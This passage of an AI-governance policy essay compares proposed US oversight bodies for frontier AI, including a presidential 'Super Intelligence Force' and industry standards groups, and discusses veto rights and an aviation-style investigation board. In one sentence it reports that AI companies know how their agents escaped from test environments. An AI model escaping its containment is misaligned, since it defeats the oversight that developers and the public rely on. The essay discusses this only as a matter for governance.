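Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and that its other members are Andrew Ferguson; Emil Michael, who runs research and engineering at the Department of War; and Scott Kupor, who heads the government's personnel office. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, also names Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

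Kupor used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that campaigned against SB 1047. None of these officials runs a health, labour or consumer finance agency, although the FTC protects consumers. The Force reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

The Force is supposed to hear from a much wider range of people. Trump told it to coordinate the government's "engagement with Consumers, Public Interest Groups, and Religious Organizations", and El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* also lists AI companies and providers of critical infrastructure. Hospitals might count as critical infrastructure, which would make this the first of these plans to give them an official contact. But the announcement did not specify what authority the Force would have, and "engagement" could range from holding public hearings to running a mailing list.

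*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the Force formally adopted its charter in mid-October. Its members also took on some of the Accord's follow-up by holding the December meeting with the companies. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* says the Force should report within 120 days on AI's risks and opportunities and on the government's role. Counted from the announcement, the report would be due on 1 February 2027, the day after the Accord's last deadline.

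Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee on AI safety, but he named no members and didn't explain how it would work.

### Seats, money and appeals

The table compares the six arrangements. "Not described" means that neither Pielemeier and colleagues nor the news reports mention a rule on the point. The words "probably" and "presumably" mark inferences from how US agencies normally work.

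| Body | Who appoints | Who pays | Who can be heard | Can it block a release? | Who can appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's agency | Presumably the president, with the Senate's consent | Not described | Probably the public, when the agency writes rules | Yes, for a significant risk of catastrophe | Probably the developer, in court |
| OpenAI's stronger CAISI | Commerce Department | Federal budget | Not described | Not addressed | Not described |
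| Google's FARO | Not described | The industry | Not described | No discretionary power | Not described, though audited companies get some protections |
| SAFA | A working group of the three companies is considering leaders | The companies | Not described | No such power described | Not described |
| The Accord's auditors and board committees | Each company | Each company | The company's own teams and its auditors | Not stated | Not described |
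| Super Intelligence Force | President Trump | Federal government | AI companies, infrastructure providers, consumers, public interest and religious groups | No such power announced | Not described |

The agency Anthropic has proposed would clearly have the power to block a release, unlike the other bodies, but it has not been created. The Force is the only body with an announced duty to deal with consumers and public interest groups, though nobody has said that it can stop anything. For the rest, the least settled question is what outsiders could do if they disagreed with a decision.

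### The case for a small group

The strongest practical reason for a small group is that a few companies hold most of the relevant evidence. They know how their agents escaped from test environments, and can probably agree on a better test within weeks if they don't have to explain each draft to hundreds of organisations. Every additional member also increases the risk that details of an unfixed weakness will leak. A body with three founding members can start work before Congress votes.

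Clayton, who chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, has made a related argument from finance, where regulators such as the Federal Reserve and the SEC worked out risk models with the industry. The record of that approach is mixed. In 2004, the SEC began a voluntary programme that let the largest investment banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital they needed. Five joined. In 2008, one went bankrupt, rivals bought two more, and the last two became ordinary bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. The SEC's chairman ended the programme that September, saying that voluntary regulation did not work. The regulators had relied on the banks for both the expertise and the conclusions, though the models weren't the only cause of the crisis.

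FINRA's procedure could keep the speed of a small group. SAFA's engineers could write a test and put it into effect at once, and a public body could then invite comments and change or cancel the test within a fixed period. Outsiders would have less influence than if they had helped write the first draft, but they could still correct it. For the hospital model, developers could use a new hacking test immediately while hospitals explained what it had missed.

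Pielemeier and colleagues count Cohere, a Canadian developer, among the competitors that have pushed back against the recent calls for regulation. The web address of Cohere's reply includes the question of who gets to define the rules. A company with far less money than Google would find any fixed cost of testing harder to cover, and could reasonably object to rivals setting that cost.

Cohere doesn't seem to oppose all common standards. In November, it joined nine other AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and France's Mistral, in signing the Paris call for AI safety and security. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that the companies promised to allow some independent testing, give early warnings and shut down systems that go wrong. Canada, France and four other countries also signed. Google, Meta, the United States and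 China did not sign, and it isn't clear how anyone would enforce the promises. This group includes more countries and smaller companies than the Accord, but it lacks some of the parties whose models matter most.

Including Cohere would make a standards body fairer to competitors but no more representative of the public. A small developer may want lighter tests for the same commercial reasons as a large one. Patients would gain only if the extra seats went to people who bear the risk, or to representatives those people had chosen.

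### Private regulators under public licence

Some designs from outside the companies combine private expertise with public supervision. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose that governments set the outcomes they want and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which would compete for clients. Clark's role at Anthropic means the design isn't wholly independent of the industry.

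In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump White House on AI, proposed that a government body license private organisations to write standards and audit developers that joined voluntarily. In return, a certified developer would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people caused by misusing its model, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The government could withdraw the licence of a private regulator that ignored violations.

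Both designs include the public supervisor that SAFA lacks. But both also let developers choose their regulator, and a developer may choose the most lenient one. Regulators would then compete to be lenient until the government noticed and withdrew a licence, which might not happen before an accident.

Under Ball's design, the hospital patient could not usually win damages from the developer if criminals used a certified model to attack her hospital. She would give up part of a remedy in return for safeguards that a private body had approved. That may be a good exchange if the safeguards make an attack much less likely, since a lawsuit would be slow and hard to win. But someone who loses part of a legal claim has at least as much reason to sit on the certifying body as the developer that gains protection.

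An early version of California's SB 813, which state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, used a similar plan. The Attorney General would designate "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" to certify developers, and certification would help a developer defend itself in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill defined these organizations by the work they would do and did not specify who had to belong to them, so despite the name, one run entirely by engineers could have qualified. California's voters elect the Attorney General, so they would have had some indirect influence over the choice of regulators.

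### Vetoes and separate tasks

Giving affected groups a veto would be a much bigger change than giving them a seat on an oversight body. German workers already have something close to a veto. An employer that wants to introduce technology capable of monitoring its staff needs the agreement of the works council, which the staff elect. If the two sides can't agree, the decision goes to a conciliation committee with members from both sides and a neutral chair. The arrangement works because it covers one use of a technology in one workplace, where it is clear who is affected.

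A veto over the release of a general-purpose model would be much harder to manage. If ten groups each had a veto, and each independently had a 90% chance of accepting a given release, the release would go ahead only about 35% of the time. Groups could also threaten to use their veto to win something unrelated to safety. A patients' body with a veto over the use of a model in hospitals, and a neutral committee to settle disputes, would avoid most of these problems. But it wouldn't protect patients from criminals using the model outside the hospital, and that risk would still need a limit on the release itself.

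Separate bodies could also specialize. Governments could demand documents and stop releases, research institutes could test models, and civil society groups could collect reports of harm from people whom officials and engineers seldom meet. The danger is that none of them would have to act on what the others found.

American aviation addresses that problem by separating investigation from regulation. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but can't regulate airlines, which is the Federal Aviation Administration's job, so its investigators can criticise the regulator as well as the airline. When the board recommends a change, the transport department must reply within 90 days and give its reasons if it refuses.

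A similar board for AI could investigate break-ins like the one at Hugging Face and publish its findings. Hospital associations and research institutes could send it evidence, and the regulator would have to respond publicly to its recommendations. The board would also need the power to demand records from developers, which the aviation investigators have and METR lacked.
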